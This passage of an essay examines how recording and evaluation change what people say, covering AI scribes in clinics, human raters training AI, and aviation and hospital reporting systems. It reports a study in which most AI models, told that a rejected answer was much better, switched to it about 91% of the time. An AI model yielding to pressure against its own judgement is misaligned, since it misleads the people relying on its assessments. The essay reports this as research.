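The closest thing to a behavioural test is *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 family doctors in the Netherlands. It followed them for two days without a scribe and two days with one, a total of 535 consultations. Patients' ratings of communication barriers hardly changed (a difference of −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.17). In interviews with 48 patients from the days with the scribe, most said it would not stop them from discussing sensitive topics. A few who already found psychological problems hard to talk about thought the scribe might make this slightly harder.

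However, most patients did not notice the microphone, and some doctors usually did not explain the tool because that took time. The patients' calm is therefore weak evidence about people who know that a device is listening. The same is true of the crime victims in Maryland who did not notice police cameras.

Medical notes written with the scribe contained 20% fewer symptoms (interval 8% to 31% fewer). Patients may have been holding back, but the software could also have left symptoms out, and several doctors complained that it sometimes missed essential information. The software is the more likely cause because the part of the note for the patient's own account became 15% longer even as the number of symptoms fell. Researchers could check by comparing the notes with the audio to see whether the software omitted symptoms that patients had mentioned.

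Other studies measured whether patients like scribes. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford, 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 73.6% wanted their clinician to use one again. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no change in patient satisfaction. Patients can withhold information, such as how much they drink, and still be satisfied with a visit because their doctor looked at them instead of a keyboard.

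### Switching the scribe off

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, watching five at work and asking the other twelve to demonstrate how they used their AI scribes. Seven doctors described patients whose willingness to disclose seemed to depend on the scribe. One patient agreed to it at first but later asked the doctor to turn it off.

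Another man refused to let his doctor record a conversation about a very sensitive matter, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". If so, limits on storage or use would not have reassured him, because he objected to having a third party in the conversation. This is the doctor's guess, though, and the researchers did not interview patients.

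Doctors also know only about the patients who speak up. Asking to turn the scribe off reveals that something embarrassing is coming, so a shy patient may find it easier not to mention it at all.

Some doctors try to anticipate the problem. One in Toronto usually didn't mention the scribe at very sensitive appointments if the patient was new to it, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. Clinicians in New York told Lawrence and colleagues that they relied on a "gut feeling" to spot "the patients who won't like it". This may protect candour in the visits where it matters most, but it depends on the doctor guessing correctly, and a patient who looks relaxed may have come to talk about an addiction.

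An AI scribe might also make some patients more open. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that it can replace a human scribe, so that fewer people are present at an intimate examination. A patient who would be embarrassed in front of a human scribe may prefer software. Whether an AI scribe inhibits a patient therefore depends partly on whether it replaces another person in the room or a doctor typing alone.

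### How doctors change what they say

Recording affects the doctor too. Ten of the Toronto doctors thought scribes helped patients understand more, for example because doctors now described examinations aloud so the software could note them. An internist in New York felt "forced to speak out loud a lot" and thought this was probably for the better. These accounts suggest greater care, but they again come from the doctors themselves.

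Older research with human observers provides behavioural evidence of such care. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. It also cites survey evidence that about half of physicians oppose recording medical visits because they fear lawsuits.

Doctors also leave some thoughts unsaid for the patient's sake. A doctor in Toronto felt a lump, told the patient that it needed further investigation, and wrote only afterwards that the mass was "concerning". She would have been tactful without a scribe, so the recording did not cause her to hold back. But a scribe captures only what people say aloud, so she had to add her real assessment to the record herself. A company that judged its scribe by comparing the draft with the audio would not notice that the assessment was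 missing.

### Choosing which conversations to record

Hardly any of this research assigned recording at random. Researchers can instead compare recorded and unrecorded visits in the same clinic, but then someone has chosen which visits to record. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, for example, emergency doctors at Stanford decided visit by visit whether to use the scribe. That study was about paperwork, but letting doctors choose this way would badly distort a study of candour.

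Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a sensitive problem, and all of them mention it whether or not a scribe is listening. Their doctors leave the scribe off in 60 of these visits because they sense the patient is uneasy, and in 140 of the other 900 visits. Patients then mention a sensitive problem in 40 of 800 recorded visits (5%) and 60 of 200 unrecorded visits (30%). The scribe would appear to prevent most disclosures, even though it didn't change what any patient said.

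Using the scribe for whole sessions reduces this problem. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* compared 78 consultations with a scribe and 91 without one, in matched sessions by the same nine clinicians, four of whom began with the scribe. But the study was designed to measure how clinicians spend their time, and it is too small to detect a change in rare disclosures. If a tenth of patients had something sensitive to raise, each group would include only about eight or nine of them.

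A larger trial could randomly choose the sessions in which doctors use a scribe and make sure that patients know about it. Each patient would privately mark on a form which topics she hoped to raise before the visit began, and afterwards which ones she had raised. The forms would let researchers compare the two groups without recording the visits that had no scribe. Researchers would have to keep patients who refused the scribe in their assigned group, because leaving them out would remove the people most likely to hold back.

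The same method would work for meetings. A company could switch on its note-taker for a random half of its safety meetings, then use an anonymous survey after every meeting to ask participants whether they had kept an objection to themselves.

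## How people rate and train AI when they know their answers matter

Companies pay raters for their answers, so raters know the answers will be kept and used. Like patients and office workers, they may worry about who reads the record. They may also want to influence what the AI learns, as Tobias Weinberg did when he held back jokes that his language model might repeat.

### Turning down money to train an AI

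In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and told the others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept doing so when they played again, knowing that no AI would learn from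 their choices.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments in more detail. Over 24 rounds, participants received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. Offers of $3 or less counted as unfair. The paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, but its test statistics imply roughly the following differences.

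| Experiment | Who would face the trained AI | People training / control group | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 110 / 103 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 2 | The participant | 127 / 101 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| 2 | Only other people | 107 / 101 | 0.69 standard deviations |

People who trained an AI for strangers were as strict as people who trained one for themselves, so the hope of getting better offers later does not explain the result. However, participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents and, on average, less than one cent. People usually accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake.

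The design also leaves open whether people wanted to teach the AI or felt watched. In every round, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with a reminder that the offer would train an AI. The control group saw no webcam. Some people may have rejected low offers because the picture made them want to look principled. Showing the control group the same picture would separate the two explanations.

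### Dishonesty or teaching?

Suppose a participant would normally accept $2 but rejects it because an AI is learning from her. Her choice is misleading if it is meant to show what she would normally accept, but it is a sincere answer about what the AI should offer. She is expressing an opinion about fairness, not hiding one, so she isn't guarded in the sense used here.

Whether this harms the training depends on the company's goal. A company trying to predict which offers people accept would predict too many rejections, but one that wants its AI to make fair offers might learn more from people who know they are teaching it. RLHF is closer to the second case because raters judge which answer is better, so a wish to teach is less of a problem there.

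Some people want to teach an AI bad things, though. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and had to shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. These users were sincere in that they wanted the chatbot to behave this way.

It is also unclear how much the players in the ultimatum game thought about teaching. The researchers did not ask about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their usual dislike of unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025). This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers, in some cases including the participants' own. A calculating participant would accept low offers to earn money now and teach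 the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as a sign of intuition.

The result is evidence against a plan to make money. But someone can think carefully and decide that fairness matters more to her than a few cents, so her rejection doesn't show that she decided quickly.

People also adjust their behaviour for their own benefit. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a music recommendation experiment in which half of the participants were told that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. The other half were told only that their behaviour would help researchers learn about people's musical tastes. Both groups knew that their behaviour would be studied, but those who expected recommendations adapted it to how they thought the algorithm worked. What people are told a record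 will be used for can therefore change how they behave, even when the recording is the same.

Even after a company promises to stop training AI on someone's choices, the habit that Treiman and colleagues found may keep her from immediately choosing as she ordinarily would.

### When an AI does the assessing

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants to test whether people present themselves differently to an AI than to a person. Most participants applied, or imagined applying, for a job, a college place or membership of a research pool. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

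The effects were mostly small to moderate. In one study of 513 people, the average score for an analytical approach was 6.00 out of 7 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Four replications found differences of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. The difference was 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for a real job as an event planner, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the hiring platform. It was similar among 1,789 people who ranked their own traits to qualify for a real research pool.

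In another study, people who described themselves without expecting any assessment averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both, but more than twice as much for the AI.

Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer hired only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure probably overstates the effect of the assessor. People rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice, so some would cross the threshold even with the same assessor. One would also need to subtract the people who would get the job only with a human assessor.

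The effect depends on what people believe an AI values. It disappeared when the researchers asked participants to consider that the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. It shrank when participants learned that a human would make the final decision.

Companies that use AI to check raters' written explanations could run into a similar problem. A rater might report a wrong date because she expects software to recognise it as a good reason, but not mention that the answer felt cold. In exploratory results from Goergen and colleagues, people assessed by an AI also described themselves as giving less weight to ethical and social considerations, which raters often have to judge. But the participants were describing themselves, not rating an AI's answers.

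### Labellers who expected a review

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) studied a task closer to what raters do. He paid 220 Americans to label 50 blurred images each; image labeling is common in AI training. Participants chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and then saw an AI's suggestion. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to its answer.

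Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus for a correct final answer in one randomly chosen round. Almog told a random half that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay.

| Measure | No review expected | Change when people expected a review | 95% confidence interval |
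|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's answer | 44.0% | −4.5 points | −8.6 to −0.4 |
| Correct final answers | 80.9% | −2.7 points | −4.9 to −0.5 |

Almog estimates that people gave up advice that was right 85% of the time for answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. Before they saw the AI's suggestion, the two groups were equally accurate and took about the same time, so expecting a review didn't make people more careful. However, Almog had deliberately chosen a task in which extra effort helps little.

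The software logged both groups' choices, so the experiment varied only whether those choices were reviewed. The review covered how often people switched answers, not how often switching made them right, and Prat's model predicts distortion under this kind of review. Some participants may have given an answer they thought was probably wrong to avoid seeming dependent on the AI. If so, they were guarded, but Almog measured only their choices, not their beliefs.

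Forty-two people who expected the review said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 who did not expect it. In an exploratory comparison, the whole effect came from participants who were not white, whose use of the AI fell by 9.6 points more than white participants' use did. The subgroups are small, so this needs a larger study.

### Do raters have preferences to hide?

A rater can hide a preference only if she has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many form opinions only when asked.

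Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who had scored similar material more than once. In PRISM, scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

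The headline inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is too high because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in harmfulness. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave very different scores to the same exchange. They classed 25 as ratings with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only one case looked like a genuine opinion that had not yet settled. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent ratings, and most ratings in both datasets were consistent.

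Inconsistent raters also judged requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts rather than averaging out. Part of the effect may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to contradict herself, so a group of consistent raters will tend to include the strictest ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

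### Choices that people did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped. Wu hired 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Ten times, raters saw a new page with an answer labeled as their choice and had to explain why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

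People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. One participant chose an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a rejected answer with the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

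Some people noticed the swaps but said nothing. Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. If all twenty had noticed every swap, 60% of the swaps would have gone unnoticed, not 91%. Some of the nine may have realized only when the questionnaire made them think about it, so the true figure is probably between the two.

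Wu considers the difference between an unspoken objection and an unnoticed swap unimportant for training, because both produce the same data, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem. The nine people may have had something to report and decided not to. Wu admitted only people whose earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work, so they had a reason to avoid trouble with a client.

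Raters normally click on an answer before they explain it, and Wu made the swap after the click, so the 91% is also not an error rate for training data. His experiment suggests that many raters have such weak preferences, or remember the answers so poorly, that they will defend the opposite choice moments later.

Replacing raters with AI models, which have no job to lose, would not necessarily help. Wu tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most detected the error when he calmly attributed to them a choice they had not made. But when he told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

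### Unstable and hidden preferences

Unstable and hidden preferences affect the reward model differently. An unstable preference changes when someone asks the rater again, while a hidden preference may be stable but differs from the one the rater reports.

Suppose again that 30% of raters prefer answer A and 70% prefer B. If a share f of all answers flips at random, the share who choose A becomes

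0.3 × (1 − f) + 0.7 × f

With f = 0.2, this is 38%. The difference in reward scores, r(A) − r(B), shrinks from −0.85 to −0.49, but B still wins, as it does whenever fewer than half of the answers flip. Hiring more raters makes this clearer. In the earlier example, however, A won because some raters chose it to please the company, so hiring more raters would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

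Unstable preferences are not always random, though. Raters with no real opinion may tend to choose the longer answer, which would bias the data toward longer answers. Random flips can also do more damage on close questions. Wu trained small reward models on data with some of the labels swapped. The models learned almost nothing useful when he swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. Swapping 10% of all pairs at random lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company that monitored accuracy would probably not have noticed.

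A company can find unstable preferences by showing raters the same pair of answers twice, rewording the question or reversing the order. It can then write clearer questions, average several ratings, or let people say they have no preference. Removing names would not help, because these raters have no stable preference to reveal.

When raters hide their preferences, the remedy is to reduce what they risk by answering, for example by making ratings anonymous or credibly limiting how they will be used. Randomised response could estimate how many raters are hiding something. Repeating the question would not provide that estimate, because a rater who always picks the flattering answer to please her team lead is consistent. A filter that removes inconsistent raters would keep her and exclude a candid colleague who sometimes changes her mind.

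### Instructions, screening and pay

Some ratings reflect neither kind of preference, because the company has told raters what to prefer. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to a survey, because it collects people's judgements, and to content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They point out that companies instruct raters on what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single verdict.

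A rater who follows such guidelines against her own taste is doing the job she accepted. She isn't being guarded, since she would do the same if her answers weren't recorded. But the company should not describe her ratings as her preferences, and it won't learn that she thinks a guideline is wrong unless it asks her separately.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes one project that, before applicants rated anything, tested whether they could identify offensive content, compare answers consistently and write replies on sensitive subjects. Such tests remove careless people, but applicants may also learn from them that they can lose work by making unusual judgements.

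Raters on platforms such as Prolific depend on the approval of one client to get work from the next. Participants earned an average of $11.20 for about half an hour in Almog's study and about $10 an hour in Treiman and colleagues' study, but companies may pay differently from researchers. Some companies also monitor their raters, as xAI set out to do with its tutors. It is much less clear whether AI companies dock the pay of raters who often disagree with the guidelines, or give them less work. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that the company discloses too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate it properly.

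If a company doesn't tell raters how it treats disagreement, they have to guess, and a rater who fears a penalty may hold back even if there is none.

### A proposal: planting known flaws

None of these experiments randomly varied whether anyone kept raters' answers or could trace them to a person. An AI company could test the effects of both with the trial proposed below.

The company would give testers transcripts of an AI agent's work, some with flaws it had planted. Researchers would know where the flaws were, so they could count the ones testers don't report. Some flaws would be harmless to report, such as a wrong date. Others would be unwelcome news, such as flattery in a style the company likes or a fault that would delay a launch. Researchers would use the transcripts without planted flaws to identify testers who object to everything in order to look rigorous.

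The company would then randomly assign testers to one of four conditions.

| | Comments deleted after a week | Comments kept in a searchable archive |
|---|---|---|
| **Random code that nobody can link to a name** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Name visible to the team lead** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Testers in the named and archived groups should report more wrong dates if records make them careful, and fewer of the unwelcome flaws if records make them guarded. Both could happen at once, so the company should count the two kinds of report separately.

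Suppose that 60% of testers report an unwelcome flaw under a code and 50% report it under their own names. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of testers needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each side needs roughly 390 people, or 780 in total. The same sample can be used to test the effect of deletion, because half of each side would be in the archived groups. Testing whether names matter more when the company keeps an archive would take about four times as many people, if that difference is also ten points. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 people on each side.

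Showing each tester several flaws reduces the number of testers needed, but not in proportion to the number of flaws, because someone who reports one flaw is more likely to report the next. If each tester saw ten unwelcome flaws, and the correlation between any two of one person's reports were 0.2, about 110 testers in each group would be enough to detect the ten-point fall.

The trial could also measure preferences by having testers compare pairs of answers in which neither is wrong but one is in the company's favoured style. If 70% of the named testers chose that style and only 60% of the unnamed testers did, the gap would be evidence that some testers hid their preferences, although it wouldn't show which ones. Repeating a few pairs would show how much testers' choices vary even when the answers are the same.

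The promises would have to be true, and testers would have to know about them. At the end, researchers should ask what each tester believed about anonymity and deletion. As in the proposed scribe trial, they should still compare the groups as assigned, including testers who distrusted the promise of anonymity.

Testers hired for an afternoon have little to lose, so the company should include people whose contracts it might not renew. Colleagues who compare notes could discover that some are anonymous and others are not. Assigning whole teams to the same condition would reduce this problem but require more people. The company would also have to tell testers afterwards that it had planted flaws, which might make them look harder for flaws in the next trial, whatever it promised them about the record.

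## How reporting systems protect people who admit faults

When a company plants flaws in a trial, it knows how many its testers kept quiet about. It cannot count the real faults that people keep quiet about, and the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. American aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. Airlines record their pilots' conversations on every flight, while the government runs a separate system for the same pilots to report their own errors.

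### A report that NASA destroys

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that could have warned other airlines, but United shared it only within the company. Two months later TWA Flight 514 crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and brought in NASA to run it in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting a programme it ran itself.

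The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report.

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. Her name and address go on a strip at the top, and NASA stamps the form with the date and time.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that others could run into, NASA sends a warning, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
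3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may phone the reporter to ask questions.
4. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter and removes her name, her address and the time stamp from its own files.
5. The coded report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

An agency that keeps no record of who reported can't normally reward anyone for reporting. Returning the strip solves this problem because it lets the reporter prove that she filed, without letting anyone else look up whether she did.

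She may need that proof because a report can spare her a penalty. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

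The FAA is not allowed to ask who wrote a report, and NASA is not allowed to tell the agency, according to the FAA's page about the database. A federal rule quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, with some exceptions. Under an older version of the FAA's guidance, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names still on them.

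A hypothetical example shows how these rules make it safer to admit a fault. A pilot has strayed from her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out. If a suspension would do her 100 units of harm, keeping quiet does her 5 units of harm on average, while confessing to the FAA might do her the full 100. Reporting to NASA does her almost no harm, and the waiver still covers her if a controller noticed the error and told the FAA, so reporting is now less risky than staying silent.

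### Two million reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year the total had reached 2,068,784.

This growth doesn't show that pilots have become more candid. NASA now accepts reports online, and the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Some pilots probably file mainly to protect their licences. A reference entry titled *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for a valid statistical sample. If reports of crews lining up with the wrong runway doubled, crews might be making the mistake more often or admitting it more often.

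ASRS also offers everyone the same protection, so there is no comparison group to show how many reports the waiver brings in.

The fixes that resulted from reports are better evidence of the system's value. NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that marks closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Nobody needed to know which pilot had been confused to fix either problem.

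More and more airlines have software that searches flight data for deviations, and many encourage crews to write a report when it flags one. A pilot who expects the data to reveal her error has less to lose by explaining it. New York police officers similarly filed more stop reports once they wore cameras. The pilot's report can also supply a cause that the flight data can't show, such as that she descended too fast because she had misheard an instruction.

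### The microphone above the pilots

The cockpit voice recorder is an ambient recorder that runs whenever the aircraft has power, overwriting the oldest audio as it goes. A microphone, usually on the overhead panel between the pilots, picks up their conversation, alarms, engine noise and the click of switches. The first recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound. Later rules required two hours, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises this to 25 hours.

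The FAA extended the recording period because investigators kept losing evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, listed 14 cases of overwritten audio between 2003 and 2018 and at least 14 more by January 2024. The loss of the recording from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 prompted another FAA alert about preserving audio (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

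The deadlines below come from the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The second and third rows cover only aircraft that already need a recorder.

| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of at least 27,000 kg, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
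| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

American law strictly limits the use of cockpit recordings after an accident or incident. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not publish the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. NTSB employees who leak a recording face discipline, according to the agency's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

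Under the U.S. Code, a judge must examine the recording in private before people who sue over a crash can get it. The judge may release it to a party only if the available transcript isn't enough for that party to get a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence.

The FAA is not allowed to use a recording to fine a pilot or take away her licence. But once it returns the recorder to the airline, it cannot control what the airline does with the audio.

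Many pilots see this as the weak point. Of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Fourteen individuals and one pilots' union feared discipline or prosecution. Four individuals and another union warned that crews might censor themselves for fear that their employers would misunderstand a conversation, and that this could cause mishaps. Three individuals pointed out that 25 hours of audio would include earlier flights unrelated to an incident.

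The FAA replied that a longer recording would not change how it handles the audio, and that pilots should raise concerns about airlines with the airlines. The reply describes the FAA's legal powers fairly, but it doesn't address pilots' fear of employers who can listen to the recordings.

An airline could test whether crews censor themselves more when recordings are kept longer. Until 2030, some airliners will carry two-hour recorders and others 25-hour ones. The airline could assign crews to each type at random, tell them which they have, and use trained observers on both to compare how often crews raise doubts during the flight. Both recorders run all the time, so the trial would isolate the effect of how long the audio is kept.

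### Why pilots oppose cameras

Investigators have wanted video in airliner cockpits for decades. The debate resumed after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025 and a preliminary report raised the question of whether a pilot had cut off the fuel. Willie Walsh, the head of the airlines' trade association, said video might have helped, according to Reuters' *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders*. Reuters also describes a helicopter crash in Australia in which factory-installed video showed the pilot using a phone and eating for much of the flight. The NTSB argues in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* that video would have been extremely helpful after several crashes.

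Pilots' unions reply that the existing recorders provide enough evidence and that airlines or broadcasters would misuse the footage. The Air Line Pilots Association says that when pilots accepted voice recorders in the 1960s, they were promised that only accident investigators would use the tapes. But in 1989 a television news programme played the audio from Delta Flight 1141, which had crashed on take-off, killing 14 people (Fox News, *Pilots Say They Oppose Cockpit Cameras*).

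*Airborne Image Recorders* (2021), by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists later leaks, including audio from the Germanwings crash. IFALPA opposes cameras until such misuse is effectively prevented. In a separate statement, it says that airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes, so it wants pilots to keep a button that erases the recording.

The federation has also claimed, in a statement quoted by AIN (2015), that crews on video "mostly focus on avoiding behavioral mistakes" at the expense of solving problems, and that they become less willing to report events. But the federation exists to defend pilots' interests, and the statement gives no figures.

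Some opponents of cockpit cameras seem to care more about whether they can trust the limits on how recordings are used than about the camera itself. John Cox, a former safety official of the Air Line Pilots Association, told Reuters he could see an argument for cameras if confidentiality were assured around the world. American law restricts the publication of cockpit video much as it does audio, but it can't bind foreign investigators or prevent leaks. Some governments have renewed proposals for continuous video on aircraft, including in cockpits, according to IATA's *The Use of Surveillance in Civil Aviation* (2026).

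### Anonymous and confidential reports in hospitals

Hospitals also rely on staff to report mistakes, but these reports alone miss most of what goes wrong. In a 1995 study, Cullen and colleagues used methods other than incident reports to find 54 medication injuries in an American teaching hospital. Staff had reported three of them. Fear of blame is one possible reason, but busy staff may also skip a form or not recognise that a drug caused the harm.

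A hospital that wants more reports can make them anonymous, so that nobody ever learns who reported, or confidential, so that a few people know but may not tell the reporter's managers. ASRS analysts can phone a reporter because the system is confidential rather than anonymous until NASA returns the identification strip.

A follow-up call to the reporter can matter more than the number of reports. Suppose a hospital receives 100 signed reports a year and can act on 80 of them after asking the reporters questions. It switches to anonymous reports and receives 180, but many contain only something like "wrong dose given, labels look alike", and nobody can ask which labels. If the hospital can act on 40% of them, it has 72 useful reports, fewer than before. A confidential system that attracted 150 reports, 80% of them usable, would give it 120.

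These numbers are invented, and anonymous forms might still work better in a hospital whose staff distrust every promise of confidentiality. But Lelkes and colleagues found that anonymous survey answers were less accurate, which points to the same danger.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also separates learning from blame. Reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations generally cannot be used in court, but the Act does not protect the patient's medical record. A nurse's account of why she confused two drugs can therefore stay confidential, while the chart still shows which drug she gave and when.

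### What protects people who report on AI

An employee who sees a fault in an AI system can tell her manager, use an internal reporting channel or go to a regulator. The law now protects some of these reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors at least once a quarter.

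The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a rater who works for an outside contractor, or an engineer with other duties who happens to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more widely, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more groups of people, including contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees. It requires those who receive reports to keep the reporter's identity confidential. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online channel where people can report anonymously and still answer the office's questions. This avoids the main drawback of anonymous hospital forms, which is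 that no one can ask the reporter for more detail.

Both laws are designed for people who expose wrongdoing or serious danger, usually by others, whereas ASRS is for people who admit their own mistakes, such as a pilot who turned the wrong way. A tester who approved an agent's work without reading it and later finds a fault has broken no AI law, and neither law prevents her employer from holding the mistake against her. A rater who thinks the company's preferred style is dishonest has nothing illegal to report either. Companies could protect such people through their own rules, but they would first have to decide that hearing an admission is more useful to them than punishing it.

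### Sued for warning and for slowing down

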